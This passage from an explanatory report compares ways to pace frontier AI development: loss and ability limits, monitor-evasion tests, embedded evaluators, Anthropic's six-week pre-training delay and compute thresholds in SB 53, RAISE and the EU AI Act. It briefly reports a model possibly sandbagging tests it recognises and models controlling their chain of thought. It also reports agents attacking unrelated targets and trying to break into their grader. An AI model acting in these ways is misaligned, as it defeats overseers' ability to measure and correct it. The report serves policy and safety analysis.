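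Larsen and colleagues think even a simple version of Pachocki's limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it. They expect people to notice the worst cheating, and companies could improve the rule over time. They are more worried about what happens when a limit ends. If researchers keep finding better training methods that nobody is allowed to use, a company that breaks the rule or anyone who steals the methods could catch up quickly.

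Suppose a limit of 0.70 held for a year while research continued at OpenAI's recent pace. By the end of the year, the company would know how to train a base model with a loss of about 0.54. Without the limit, it could have built a model at 0.60 after about eight months, but with the limit it would have to wait until the year was over. Larsen and colleagues argue that the limit does net harm only if the rush after it ends outweighs the time gained. They would prefer to restrict research on pre-training methods as well.

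In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman is more sceptical. He thinks companies need to limit AI research itself, because methods will keep improving regardless of which models companies are allowed to train. He would rather cap companies' compute or require a delay before they deploy a model. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which Pachocki's plan requires at each milestone. Manheim would first stop all training until companies have agreed on rules.

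### What Anthropic would measure

Four days before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for preferring tests of ability without naming a concrete alternative to loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's answer is to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with several other measures.

One option is to limit the ability of the finished model, measured by an index such as the ECI. This covers both pre-training and RL, but a company gets the score only after training, though it could use loss and smaller trial runs to predict whether a planned model will cross the limit. The score also depends on the harness and on how many tokens the model may use, so a model that scores below the limit could cross it a few months later with a better harness. A model might also deliberately underperform if it recognises the test.

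An ability limit doesn't obviously suit Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own index, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, so Anthropic might be the first company to have to stop. The comparison is rough, partly because Anthropic doesn't know how OpenAI's internal model would score.

Kaplan also wants tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its chain of thought on request better than earlier models could, which makes that text easier to fake. An evaluator could have a model attempt forbidden side tasks and count how many the monitor misses. To be 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent, the evaluator would need to see it catch about 300 violations in a row. Even then, real violations might not resemble the staged ones. Of Anthropic's measures, this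 one comes closest to the danger that Pachocki's milestone is meant to address.

The remaining measures concern AI's role in building its successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much AI research AI carries out, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute. These measures could reveal a dangerous feedback loop even if no single model crossed an ability limit.

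Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some number of days before a company uses a new internal model for research on AI capabilities, so that evaluators can test the model first. If Anthropic had waited two weeks before using each of the three internal models it reported between August and November in this research, it would have lost six weeks of their use in total, but it would have learned more about each model before using it to develop the next one.

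### Outside evaluators

Outsiders can't check most of these measures from published figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Their job is to verify that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

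In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 机器之心.

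METR's first detailed look at Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how difficult the job is. According to the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, although METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing.

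Access didn't settle every question for METR either, because much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A pacing agreement that used such a threshold would need a rule for cases like this, such as treating a plausible crossing as a real one. The best argument for keeping loss among the agreement's measures is that it is much easier to determine.

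### Amodei's plan and the six-week delay

In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He thought AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them, also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

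He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: placing evaluators inside companies, setting common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He notes that legal obstacles mean companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination.

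Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. But he doubts the essay's central assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

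Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported this on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

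At the recent pace of 29 to 42 points a year, Anthropic's index would rise by about 3 to 5 points in six weeks, around half to two-thirds of the gap between Fable 5.2 and the company's best internal model. The delay's effect is probably smaller than that, because it applies to pre-training and Anthropic can still do RL on its existing base models. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the other route too.

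Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei's own estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones supports Lifland's view that the lead is too short for American companies to slow down for long on their own.

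### Legal compute thresholds

Existing laws set their thresholds by training compute instead of loss or tested ability. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and RL. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A company of that size must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send summaries of the risks from using its models internally to the state.

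New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computation cost more than $5 million. Without such a clause, a company could distill much of a large model's ability into a small one that the law doesn't cover.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users. It can also change the threshold as algorithms improve.

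The laws also differ in which compute they count. The AI Act's recitals include compute used to generate synthetic data, which SB 53's definition doesn't mention. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOPs to train a network with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. If a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters generated a third of those tokens, that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOPs. The total of 1.3 × 10^25 is above the European threshold, although the training run alone is not.

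In January 2025, Caputo warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pre-training runs are the path to more capable AI. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it also counts the compute used for RL. If a company spends 6 × 10^25 FLOPs on pre-training and the same amount on RL, the total exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26. But the law doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer questions, so a better harness or longer reasoning can make the model more capable without bringing it closer to the threshold.

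Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute shows a larger gap in SB 53. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, the law doesn't require release reports for them, even for those that advanced the frontier. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if it had trained even one model above that threshold. A developer that kept every training run below it would avoid the law's duties for frontier developers, no matter how capable its models were or how much revenue it had.

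机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. That would cover many more models, but some are already close to the line. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOPs, so whether the law covered it would depend on how much RL DeepSeek did. If efficiency doubles every year, roughly the rate Patel and Han estimated, a model that takes 10^26 FLOPs today will need only 10^25 in a little over three years. Magic's result suggests this could happen much sooner. A lower threshold would help for a while, but lawmakers would have to keep revising it or add a test of ability.

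### Which developers each limit would bind

In the example of one budget and two plans, each plan uses 4.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, so a compute threshold of 10^25 would cover both and one of 10^26 would cover neither. A loss limit of 1.83 would forbid the plan with the large base model, which has a predicted loss of 1.814, and allow the RL-heavy plan, at 1.841. An ability limit would stop whichever plan produced the stronger model.

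| Limit | Developers it would probably bind first | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training loss | Those with the best base models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | RL, better harnesses, smaller networks with the same loss |
| Tested ability | Whoever leads, by either route | Specialised models with modest general scores |
| 10^26 FLOPs per model | Those with very large runs or RL on the scale of pre-training | Many Claude models, efficient newcomers |
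| 10^25 FLOPs per model | Most large frontier developers | Very efficient developers such as Magic |
| Waiting period before internal use | Those whose models do much of their research | Progress by human researchers and older models |

The two compute thresholds "bind" a developer by imposing extra duties. None of the three laws forbids training a larger model.

A loss limit would be hard to apply to Google because it had not published its figures. xAI could meet such a limit more easily than its spending suggests, since it has shown it is willing to put as much compute into RL as into pre-training. The limit wouldn't affect companies that only do RL on other developers' open-weight models, because they wouldn't train base models.

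Chinese developers would reach a limit on loss or ability later than the American leaders. If only American companies agreed to stop there, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. DeepSeek or Moonshot could then publish the weights of a model at the limit, which anyone could train further. An American agreement could still allow some months for safety work, but to hold for longer than the American lead, it would need Chinese developers to join or be slowed down in some other way.
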